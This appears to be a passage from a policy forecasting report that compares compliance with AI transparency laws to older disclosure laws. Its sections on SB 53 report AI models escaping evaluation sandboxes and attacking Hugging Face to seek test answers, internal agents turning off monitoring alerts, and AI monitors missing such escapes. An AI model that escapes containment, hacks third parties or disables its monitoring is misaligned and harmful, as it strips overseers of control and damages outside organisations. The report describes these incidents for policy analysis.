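About 81% of those cards (1,129) carried a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners wrote that their model complied, and others that users in the EU were responsible for obeying the law. The statements seldom explained how anyone had complied, so readers usually couldn't check them. Most of the other cards were about the law itself, such as one for a chatbot trained to answer questions about it.

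The 0.033% figure is a poor measure of compliance. The AI Act doesn't require a card to mention the Act, so a provider could meet every duty and still not be counted. Most repositories on the site also hold datasets, demonstrations or narrow models, which the duties on general-purpose models don't cover. Measuring compliance would require a list of the companies that provide general-purpose models and a check of whether each has published its summary of training content, for which the EU's AI Office supplies a template. Even then, a missing summary for an older model would not be a violation until August 2027.

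The study is more useful for showing how people decide whether a law covers them. Nine cards included a claim that the act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner argued that the model was too small because it took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. That threshold comes from a non-binding Commission guideline and is not in the act's own definition. New York City employers likewise decided privately whether their hiring software was covered.

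Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many owners are relying on the act's exemption for open-source models. To qualify, a model must have a license that lets people use and modify it freely, and its owner must publish information about its architecture and training, so posting it on Hugging Face isn't enough. An earlier study they cite found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable license. An exempt model still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

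**What small developers documented before.** Other studies cited in the paper give a rough baseline for training-data duties. Among 11,682 popular dataset cards, only 3.47% described where the data came from, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. A review of 100 model cards found that they usually included technical details but mostly lacked safety information. About two thirds of the models on the site had a card in September 2026, though that count would include empty files.

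None of these people were breaking the law, because the requirements the researchers measured them against did not yet apply. But the figures suggest that most small developers covered by AB 2013 or the AI Act have never written down the sources of their data. For these developers, C, the cost of preparing the disclosure, may include working out where their data came from.

One owner announced in a discussion thread that it had retired two older image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to get ahead of the AI Act's requirements. A company that withdraws a product no longer needs to document it, so the compliance rate rises without any new disclosure. The Cornell researchers couldn't distinguish withdrawal from non-compliance among New York employers. The Hugging Face case is identifiable only because the owner explained its decision.

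Users of the site have done little to enforce the act. Only 41 discussion threads mentioned it, and 15 of those alleged a violation. One person started ten of the 15. Other users reported that person as spam in three threads, and the owners hid two. The researchers did not verify any of the allegations.

### Australian government agencies

Australia has the clearest compliance count for an AI disclosure mandate because its government has a full list of the organizations covered. A policy first issued in August 2024 requires most federal agencies, except defense and intelligence bodies, to publish a statement on their websites about how they use AI. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the website of every covered agency in November 2025 and found statements for 101 of 173, a compliance rate of 58%.

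The search could have missed a few statements. It counted only pages titled "AI transparency statement" or something very close, and some statements may have been impossible to find because the agency's website had a bad search function. Small agencies also often use a larger department's computer systems, and some of the 72 may have assumed that the department's statement covered them.

Government agencies have less reason than companies to hide their use of AI, because they have no competitors and most of their statements described routine tools such as office assistants. H should therefore be low, yet 42% still had not published a statement more than a year after the policy appeared. Overwork and inattention are more likely explanations than concealment. American government bodies also had the lowest rate of posting clinical trial results on time, 31.4%, probably for similar reasons.

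Pan and colleagues labelled every sentence of the 101 statements by topic, which allows an estimate of completeness.

| Topic | Share of the 101 statements that mention it |
|---|---|
| Compliance with laws and policies | 100% |
| Date of the statement or of updates | 98% |
| Contact details | 94% |
| How the agency monitors its AI | 92% |
| Usage patterns, in the government's classification | 91% |
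| Areas of work in which it uses AI | 80% |
| Why it uses AI | 79% |
| Whether AI affects the public | 74% |
| What it means by "AI" | 41% |

This estimate excludes the last row because a statement can be useful without a definition. At most 75 statements (74%) cover all eight other topics, since only that many mention the least-covered one. The statements have 92 omissions in total across those topics, so at least nine statements cover all eight even if each omission is in a different statement. Between 5% and 43% of the 173 agencies therefore published a statement touching on all eight. One relevant sentence was enough to count as a mention, so a stricter reading would lower both figures.

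The most common topic was the agency's own compliance with the rules, averaging eight passages per statement. The topic of most interest to citizens, whether AI affects them, was missing more often than any other except the definition. Agencies that handle welfare claims and appeals stressed that a person makes the final decision, but they seldom explained how staff review the software's output or how often they overrule it, so an outsider can't judge whether a person really does decide.

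What the agencies leave out also depends on how they define AI. The Australian Taxation Office doesn't count analysis based on fixed rules, which is consistent with the international definition it follows. Pan and colleagues point out that some fixed rules are themselves learned from data. Under that definition, an agency could train a model, convert it into fixed rules, and not have to disclose it.

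### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to get that rating. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, meant to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI had published both the framework and a system card for the model, so the accusation was about whether its disclosures were accurate.

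Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws. OpenAI argues that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It also argues that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

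The framework is public, so anyone can examine the first argument. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had used the system card to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That is a strong point about good practice, but a court would more likely ask whether OpenAI's reading was reasonable, and ambiguous wording helps the company on that question.

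The second argument depends on evidence inside OpenAI, so outsiders can raise doubts about it but can't settle them. The company based its judgment on proxy tests and the opinion of its own experts, and admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

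The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation can't count as a violation in any compliance rate, and the absence of a case can't count as compliance.

The episode helps estimate one term in the detection formula, the chance that someone notices a breach. New York City's agency noticed about one in 17 potential violations among the audits it reviewed. In this case, a small outside group compared two public documents and announced a possible violation within about a week of the release. When a promise is specific and the evidence is public, someone is likely to notice a breach, but it is uncertain whether the attorney general will act. OpenAI could lower its risk next time by explicitly writing the condition about autonomy into the framework. That would make the framework more accurate and easier to comply with, but possibly less protective.

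### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important test so far of SB 53's incident-reporting duty was a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models that nobody had to report. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters turned off. The models were in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no direct route to the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside and attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

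| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reveals that someone has broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models did it |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to widen SB 53 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on the incident |
| 30 September | The attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI, announced the next day |
| 16 November | The attorney general sues OpenAI |
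| 18 November | Governor Newsom publishes proposals for stricter rules |

The break-in fell outside most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category, a model deceiving its own developer, doesn't require harm but excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. KQED reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

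That last reason is weaker than the first. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, not escape from OpenAI itself, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would then have to show that the models had used deception against OpenAI in a way that revealed materially higher catastrophic risk. The state instead said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

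A later case comes closer to being reportable. In early October, OpenAI said that agents it was using inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The agents were doing real work, not being tested, so the exclusion would not apply. Whether the incident was reportable depends on whether the agents acted deceptively and how much it raised the risk, and OpenAI makes the first judgment on both. Reports to the state are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

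### Why OpenAI disclosed it anyway

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July is weaker evidence than it looks that developers will report serious incidents without being forced to, because the victim, Hugging Face, already knew. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, and had written about it five days earlier. OpenAI has told the state that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it. The incident therefore had a second record outside OpenAI's control, as a workplace injury does when the worker goes to a hospital. If OpenAI had stayed silent, someone else might have traced the attack to it.

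Two other disclosures are better evidence of candor, because in neither case was an injured third party about to expose the company. The day before, OpenAI had revealed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to the public code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic had disclosed that when a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, the model went further than asked and reached the wider internet.

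KQED wrote in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers did not show they had had none. Constantin reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement, so its earlier silence did not mean it had had no failures.

### Twenty-seven incidents out of eighty

California's lawsuit against OpenAI contains the closest thing to an incident-reporting rate for any AI company. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers are right, OpenAI disclosed at most 34%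 of the incidents it knew about.

The 34% figure is an allegation about what one company publishes voluntarily. It is not a compliance rate, because OpenAI had no duty to publish any of the 80 incidents. The figure may also make OpenAI's record look worse than it is. The attorney general chose the phrase "lost control", the 80 may include trivial escapes alongside serious ones, and some may have been too recent to have been written up.

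Other errors go the opposite way. The 80 are only the incidents that OpenAI noticed, and it didn't notice the largest one until the victim called. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the monitors miss an escape, it isn't counted in the denominator. Ford had the same problem when it received no signal from its cars that an airbag had opened.

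The 34% is close to the rates for Honda's injury claims (39%) and for serious injuries in Michigan (27% to 44%). This is probably a coincidence, since OpenAI, unlike Honda and the Michigan employers, was not breaking a law. Still, the similarity makes it harder to believe that AI companies are unusually forthcoming about incidents without victims.

### California's lawsuit

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to sue OpenAI. The complaint's title page cites two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies.

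The suit's title page doesn't list SB 53, but the suit could still rely on it, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law lets a prosecutor base a claim on a violation of another statute. A forecasting question about whether California will enforce SB 53 by a given date should therefore be worded to make clear whether a suit of this kind counts.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

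80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than half of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled, 100,000 customers would mean $250 million for each defendant. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which could cost more than any fine.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena with only public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman disputed this account, telling Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. Arguments over the scope of a subpoena are common,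 and a court may yet order OpenAI to hand over more.

If the allegation is right, it casts doubt on the accuracy of disclosures under SB 53. The state has no power to inspect developers, so it has few stronger tools than a subpoena, and this subpoena came about only because of a public attack on another company.

### Attempts to widen the reporting duty

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask for a stricter version. It wants the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information.

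The break-in at Hugging Face would meet that definition because the models reached five customer datasets. Many of OpenAI's other incidents probably would not. An attack by agents on OpenAI's own computers, which the attorney general's complaint also describes, involves no third party, and neither does an escape that harms nobody. The definition would therefore cover the incidents that outsiders are most likely to witness but exclude those that only the company can see.

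The monitoring requirement is the more valuable half of the proposal because it would stop American carmakers from reporting fewer crashes by collecting less data.

OpenAI has its own interests in the regulation it has requested from California. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks the request could also slow down competitors that lack OpenAI's resources. OpenAI has described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays" to its research, and a company that has already adopted such safeguards loses little if the law requires them of everyone else. One firm's support for a rule is therefore a poor guide to how others will comply with it, though OpenAI's interests don't make the proposal bad.

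The state's own proposals go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends the state standards and shutdown powers mentioned earlier. It also recommends that independent testers check models during training and development as well as after release, that companies report more kinds of safety incident, and that the state be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

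Two related bills are already signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither one by itself subjects frontier developers to inspection, but both would make it easier to require an audit later.

The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish a count of the incident reports it receives until its first annual report in 2027. Under the current definition of an incident, that count could be zero, even though the governor says AI models were involved in dozens of recent escapes and attacks on outside platforms. If the legislature then widens the definition, the count will rise the following year even if developers are no more honest and their models no more dangerous.

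## Whether AI developers will behave like other regulated firms

The compliance rates in the earlier sections come from employers, hospitals, trial sponsors, data brokers and carmakers. A forecaster who applies them to AI developers is using those organizations as the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecast starts. A large AI developer that publishes nothing is easier to catch than a typical employer, which should make compliance more likely. But an AI developer may also have more to lose from what it publishes, which would make compliance less likely.

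### Why the largest developers may comply more than most firms

The largest AI developers are few and well known. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman, says the federal bill he co-sponsors covers only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A regulator could easily write to all of them, since Britain's regulator wrote to about 1,500 employers that had not filed their pay-gap figures. Few people search ordinary employers' job adverts for violations, but reporters and campaigners do some of the checking on AI developers for free. The Midas Project took about a week to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework.

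These companies also had most of the documents before any law required them, so C, the cost of preparing the disclosure, is low. In the clinical trial record, the odds of posting results were 17 times as high for the quarter of sponsors with the most trials as for the quarter with the fewest, which suggests that practice in preparing such documents matters a great deal.

As listed American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft must also tell investors about important risks, and shareholders can sue them over misleading statements, so their lawyers already review what they publish about AI. But the duty covers only what would matter to an investor. An AI agent's escape from a test environment would matter little to investors if it cost Alphabet nothing.

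Employees are another possible check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, argued that protecting whistleblowers can bring out information beyond what developers choose to publish. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Honda's record is a reason for caution about both employees and stock-market rules, since it underreported deaths and injuries for 11 years while its shares traded in New York.

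Most of these advantages make it more likely that a document will exist. They do much less to make it complete or accurate.

### Why disclosure may cost AI developers more

Describing its training data may help someone sue an AI developer, a different risk from the loss of bargaining power a hospital may face when it posts its prices. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a developer could rationally choose to break AB 2013, California's training-data law, because full disclosure exposes it to more serious liability under copyright or privacy law.

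The amounts involved support the argument. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025. The expected penalty for a single violation of AB 2013 is at most $125, assuming a 5% chance of detection. If a full account of its data raised a developer's chance of a $1.5 billion loss by one in 12 million, that alone would cancel out the penalty:

$125 / $1,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 12,000,000

If a court counted each of 100,000 users as a separate violation, the expected penalty would rise to $12.5 million, and disclosure would have to raise the chance of the loss by about 0.8 percentage points to match it. That is still a small increase for a developer whose data includes a lot of copyrighted work.

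OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nevertheless all posted documentation around the time the law took effect. The risk of lawsuits may affect these companies less than the calculation implies, because plaintiffs can get the information in other ways. Shen and colleagues mention a case in which a federal court let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data. When copyright owners are already suing a developer, a short public summary adds little to what their lawyers will see, though it could add much more for a smaller developer that nobody has sued yet.

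The companies' disclosures fit the argument better. OpenAI's short document mentions "a variety of data sources", including public data, data from partners and data from users. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to its Gemini models, and wrote that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. They are judging usefulness, so all three documents might still satisfy a court.

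AB 2013's wording makes vague answers easy. An early version of the bill asked for "a description" of the datasets. After objections about trade secrets and feasibility, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. Vague terms raise measured compliance because almost any document satisfies them. A forecaster should expect more developers to meet AB 2013 than to publish anything a copyright owner could use.

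Google's use of "may" illustrates a different problem, which the food industry has also had. After American law began to require labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since a company runs little risk by reporting too much. A statement that the data may include copyrighted material is similarly safe because it can hardly be false, but a particular author learns nothing from it.

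Food labels also show that disclosures can be widespread but inaccurate. Nearly every packet has a label, but when the FDA tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random testing. The figure is more than 30 years old, but it comes from an industry whose regulators employ many scientists and can test the product in a laboratory.

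No such test exists for training data. A model can learn from a book without reproducing it, and it can produce a passage that its training data never contained in that form. An official therefore can't settle whether the developer's summary is true from the model's output alone, and would need access to the data itself. Shen and colleagues write that California's government has little AI expertise.

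Frequent releases add work for both developers and the outside researchers who check their reports. A developer must publish a report for each new model, though this should get easier with practice, as it seems to have done for trial sponsors. Outside researchers are more likely to fall behind. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed regular check of AI companies' disclosures. Its 2025 edition took a year to produce and covered one leading model per company. Someone will notice a missing report within days, but if a report leaves out a required item, the company may have released several newer models before anyone reads it closely.

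### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Developers would have less reason to obey state laws that they expected the federal government to cancel. As of early December 2026, Congress had not canceled any of them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the main attempts so far have come from the executive branch:

- On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.
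- On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which only Congress could enact.
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group with an interest in the question, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. States have acted as if EPIC were right. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, and New York and Illinois both completed their frontier laws after the executive order.

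Colorado is the exception. Its AI Act of 2024 imposed duties meant to prevent discrimination by algorithms. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, but before any court ruled, the state replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The suits may not have been the only reason, but a forecaster who watches only court rulings could miss changes that legislatures make to end lawsuits.

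In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers and limit state rules for three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

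Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan and Franklin among its sponsors. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state frontier laws. AB 2013's requirement to document training data doesn't obviously fall into any of these areas. New York City's hiring law applies to users of AI, and the bill would not affect state rules for users.

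The bill has progressed slowly. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). This makes floor preemption more likely than a ban on stronger state laws, although the president could veto either.

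The threat that Congress will override SB 53 probably has little effect on whether large developers publish. The FRONTIER Act would require model cards, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, so work done to comply with SB 53 would still be useful. The threat matters much more for how a forecasting question is worded, because if Congress passed the bill, every large developer might still publish a framework in 2028 even though California no longer required one.

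### What companies did with promises that nobody could enforce

AI companies' own behavior can be tested against their voluntary promises. In 2023, 15 companies made eight promises to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, protecting model weights and reporting models' limits. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 items and looks for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done each one.

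They found such evidence for 53% of the 480 combinations of company and item. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged about 41%.

The 53% is slightly generous. Eight companies made no models that produce audio or images, but each got credit for all four items on marking such content as AI-generated. Without those 32 combinations, the rate is

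(256 − 32) / (480 − 32) = 224 / 448 = 50%

It may also be too low, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing, so a company could have guarded its model weights carefully and told nobody. The two people scoring each item initially disagreed about a quarter of the time, mostly because the promises were vague.

The results for individual items are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven gave no evidence of meeting any of the three items about protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for weight security as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other figures, because three companies met two of the three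 items and the remaining two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including the largest American developers made a more specific promise, to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published their first ones between May 2024 and the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft. The timing suggests that a deadline for a specific document can get companies to publish without the threat of a fine. But these five are the most closely watched signatories, so we can't assume the others behaved the same way.

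### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average score rose and then fell back.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | What companies had already published |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies wrote for the index |
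| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers collected the rest |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loss of the progress made in 2024. That is hard to judge because the 2025 edition used new, more demanding items and added companies that scored badly, such as xAI and the image company Midjourney, both at 14.

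The rise in 2024 also came mostly from the researchers asking companies for information. For that edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items. Without that information, the 2024 average would have been about 41, the same as in 2025. The index worked like the reminders to trial sponsors, but the gain depended on companies agreeing to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, and in 2025 only 30% did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

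Some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped publishing things they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral, a French developer, lost 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. The small losses could come entirely from the harder items.

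Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens after release. AB 2013 and the EU's required summary both cover training data, so companies must disclose some of the information they are least willing to volunteer.

A company that does well on one measure can do badly on another, so forecasters should be wary of treating a company as generally open or generally secretive. IBM scored 95 on the index but only 53% on the White House promises. OpenAI led on the promises, but in the 2025 index it ranked ahead of only Meta among the six companies scored in all three editions.

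### What voluntary promises can tell a forecaster

A company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine and harms only its reputation and its own goals. A law adds an expected penalty, so the same companies should comply at least as often if a law imposed the same duty. Their voluntary compliance rate would then be a minimum for their compliance under the law.

The record of voluntary promises is an imperfect guide to compliance with a law. Companies chose whether to sign the promises, while a law also binds those that would have refused. A law can also make companies say less, as SB 53 may do by fining them for breaking promises in their own safety frameworks. The study of the White House promises did not measure what the companies would have done without them, so the promises may account for little of even the 53% average score.

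AI companies' voluntary disclosures are a better guide to what the documents will lack. When disclosure is voluntary, companies report capabilities and acceptable uses but leave out data sources, security and anything they would have to share with a government. If a law requires those items only in general terms, companies will probably answer vaguely.

These studies are also less independent than they look. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the White House study, the 2025 index, the paper on data transparency and the California report, and several of his colleagues worked on more than one of them. The researchers publish their scoring methods, so others can check them, but they share the view that AI companies should disclose more. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the 2025 index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished its scores.

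### Small developers, open-weight publishers and foreign firms

Most of the reasons to expect more compliance from the largest developers don't apply to small ones, which rarely have a legal department, aren't subject to SB 53's fine, and don't have journalists waiting for their releases. For small developers, predictions based on older disclosure laws probably need no upward adjustment, and the closest comparison is the hospital doctor who has registered one clinical trial.

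Small companies that sell to other businesses may be an exception. AI21 Labs and Writer, which makes AI tools for companies, were in the top three of the 2025 index with IBM. The four business-focused developers scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers probably ask suppliers for such information, although the index doesn't test this.

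Forecasters should not treat the release of a model's weights as a sign that its developer will publish the documents a transparency law requires, because weights do not reveal where the training data came from. In the 2025 index, the five developers that let anyone download their models scored higher on average than the eight that keep their weights private. IBM and AI21 Labs account for that difference, with an average of 81. The other three, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 30.

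Enforcement against foreign firms depends mainly on what an authority can reach. Honda is Japanese, but it sells cars in the United States and paid its $70 million penalty. A Chinese developer whose model Americans download may have no office or bank account that California could pursue. The EU has more leverage over a company that sells there than over a model already on thousands of people's computers, since withdrawing the model from the market would not remove those copies.

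The index offers only weak evidence on foreign firms. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, and neither submitted a report. American companies scored somewhat higher on average, but the two lowest-scoring companies were also American. Developers that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly on matters such as usage policies. But companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

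No single older law resembles all the duties in AI transparency laws, so the table matches each duty with the most similar one from an older law or, in one case, an audit system.

| AI duty | Closest older record | What happened there | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model (California, New York, Illinois) | Salary ranges in job adverts | About 76% of covered adverts complied | A handful of closely watched developers instead of thousands of employers |
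| Safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | UK Modern Slavery Act statements | About 60% of companies published; under a third of early statements met the formal requirements | The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework |
| Training-data documentation (AB 2013) | California supply-chain disclosures | Most of 105 retailers published, with largely symbolic content | The details could help people sue the developer |
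| Public summary of training content (EU) | Hospital price files | About 93% of hospitals posted a file; 54% met every requirement tested | Much larger fines, but no insurers' records to compare the contents with |
| Ownership statement (New York, Illinois) | Registration of data brokers in California | Unknown, because nobody can count the brokers that never registered | So few developers that a missing name is obvious |
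| Independent audit (Illinois) and bias audit (New York City) | Pollution audits in Gujarat, with auditors whom the plants chose and paid | Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit; the real share was 59% | Auditors judge policies or statistics, which are harder to recheck than a chimney |
| Labels and notices for AI content (EU, Article 50) | Food labels | Nearly all products have them; 48% misstated vitamins A and C in 1994 | A missing label is hard to notice if the content looks human-made |
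| Incident reports (California, New York, Illinois, EU) | Employers' reports of serious injuries in Michigan | Employers reported 27% to 44% | Many AI incidents hurt nobody, so no hospital or insurer has a record of them |

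## Turning the record into a forecast

A forecaster can start with an older law's compliance rate, as long as they adjust it one step at a time and write down each step, so that anyone can see later which one was wrong. The adjustments are needed because no older law resembles an AI law closely enough for its rate to be copied.

### The steps in order

1. Write a question that someone can settle. It has to name the organizations, the level of compliance, the date and the evidence that will decide the answer. It should also fix the legal definitions. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so the same words could cover different companies by the time the question closes.
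2. Choose the reference class by the type of duty, not by the industry. A Michigan factory's injury reports are a better guide to AI incident reports than anything a software company posts on its website.
3. Start from that class's rate, measured at the same level of compliance and at a similar age of the law.
4. Adjust for enforcement and the type of firm. Write each adjustment in percentage points and note whether it comes from a measured effect or from judgment.
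5. Update on early results from AI laws. This step comes after the adjustments because AI results already reflect AI enforcement and AI firms. A forecaster who adjusted them afterwards would count the same differences twice.
6. State a range as well as a single figure.
7. Fix the date and the source for scoring before any results arrive.

### Multiplying the levels of compliance

The share of organizations that comply fully is the product of three rates:

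published × complete, if published × accurate, if complete

If 90% publish, 60% of those documents are complete and 80% of the complete ones are accurate, the result is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43

Fewer than half comply fully, although none of the three rates is below 60%.

The second and third rates must be calculated only from the documents that passed the previous level. About 93% of American hospitals had posted a price file of some kind in early 2023, and 54% of all hospitals met every requirement that the auditors tested. The rate to use in the chain is therefore 54 / 93, or 58%. Multiplying 0.93 by 0.54 would give 50%, which is too low because it counts the hospitals without a file twice.

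Often nobody has measured the last rate. It is then better to multiply by a range than to leave that level out. In the example above, if accuracy could be from 50% to 95%, full compliance is between 27% and 51%.

### Updating on a handful of new cases

Early AI results usually cover only a few companies, so they should supplement the older record rather than replace it. A beta distribution combines the two. It describes how likely each possible compliance rate is, and its shape depends on two numbers that act like counts of the organizations that complied (a) and those that did not (b). The average rate is a / (a + b), and each new case adds one to a or to b.

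Suppose the older record gives a starting rate of 70%, and the forecaster gives it the weight of ten cases, so a is 7 and b is 3. Then four AI firms come due and three of them comply:

(7 + 3) / (10 + 4) = 10 / 14 = 71%

The rate hardly changes because three in four is close to what the forecaster expected. If none of the four had complied, it would have fallen to 7 in 14, or 50%.

The weight is the number of new cases it would take to count as much as the whole older record. It is tempting to use the size of the older study, but that is a mistake. The 2019 count of clinical trials covered 4,209 trials, which fixes the rate for that law very precisely and leaves open how well one law's rate predicts another's. The spread between laws is a better guide. For a set of rates with average m and standard deviation s (a measure of how far they typically lie from the average),

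weight = m × (1 − m) / s² − 1

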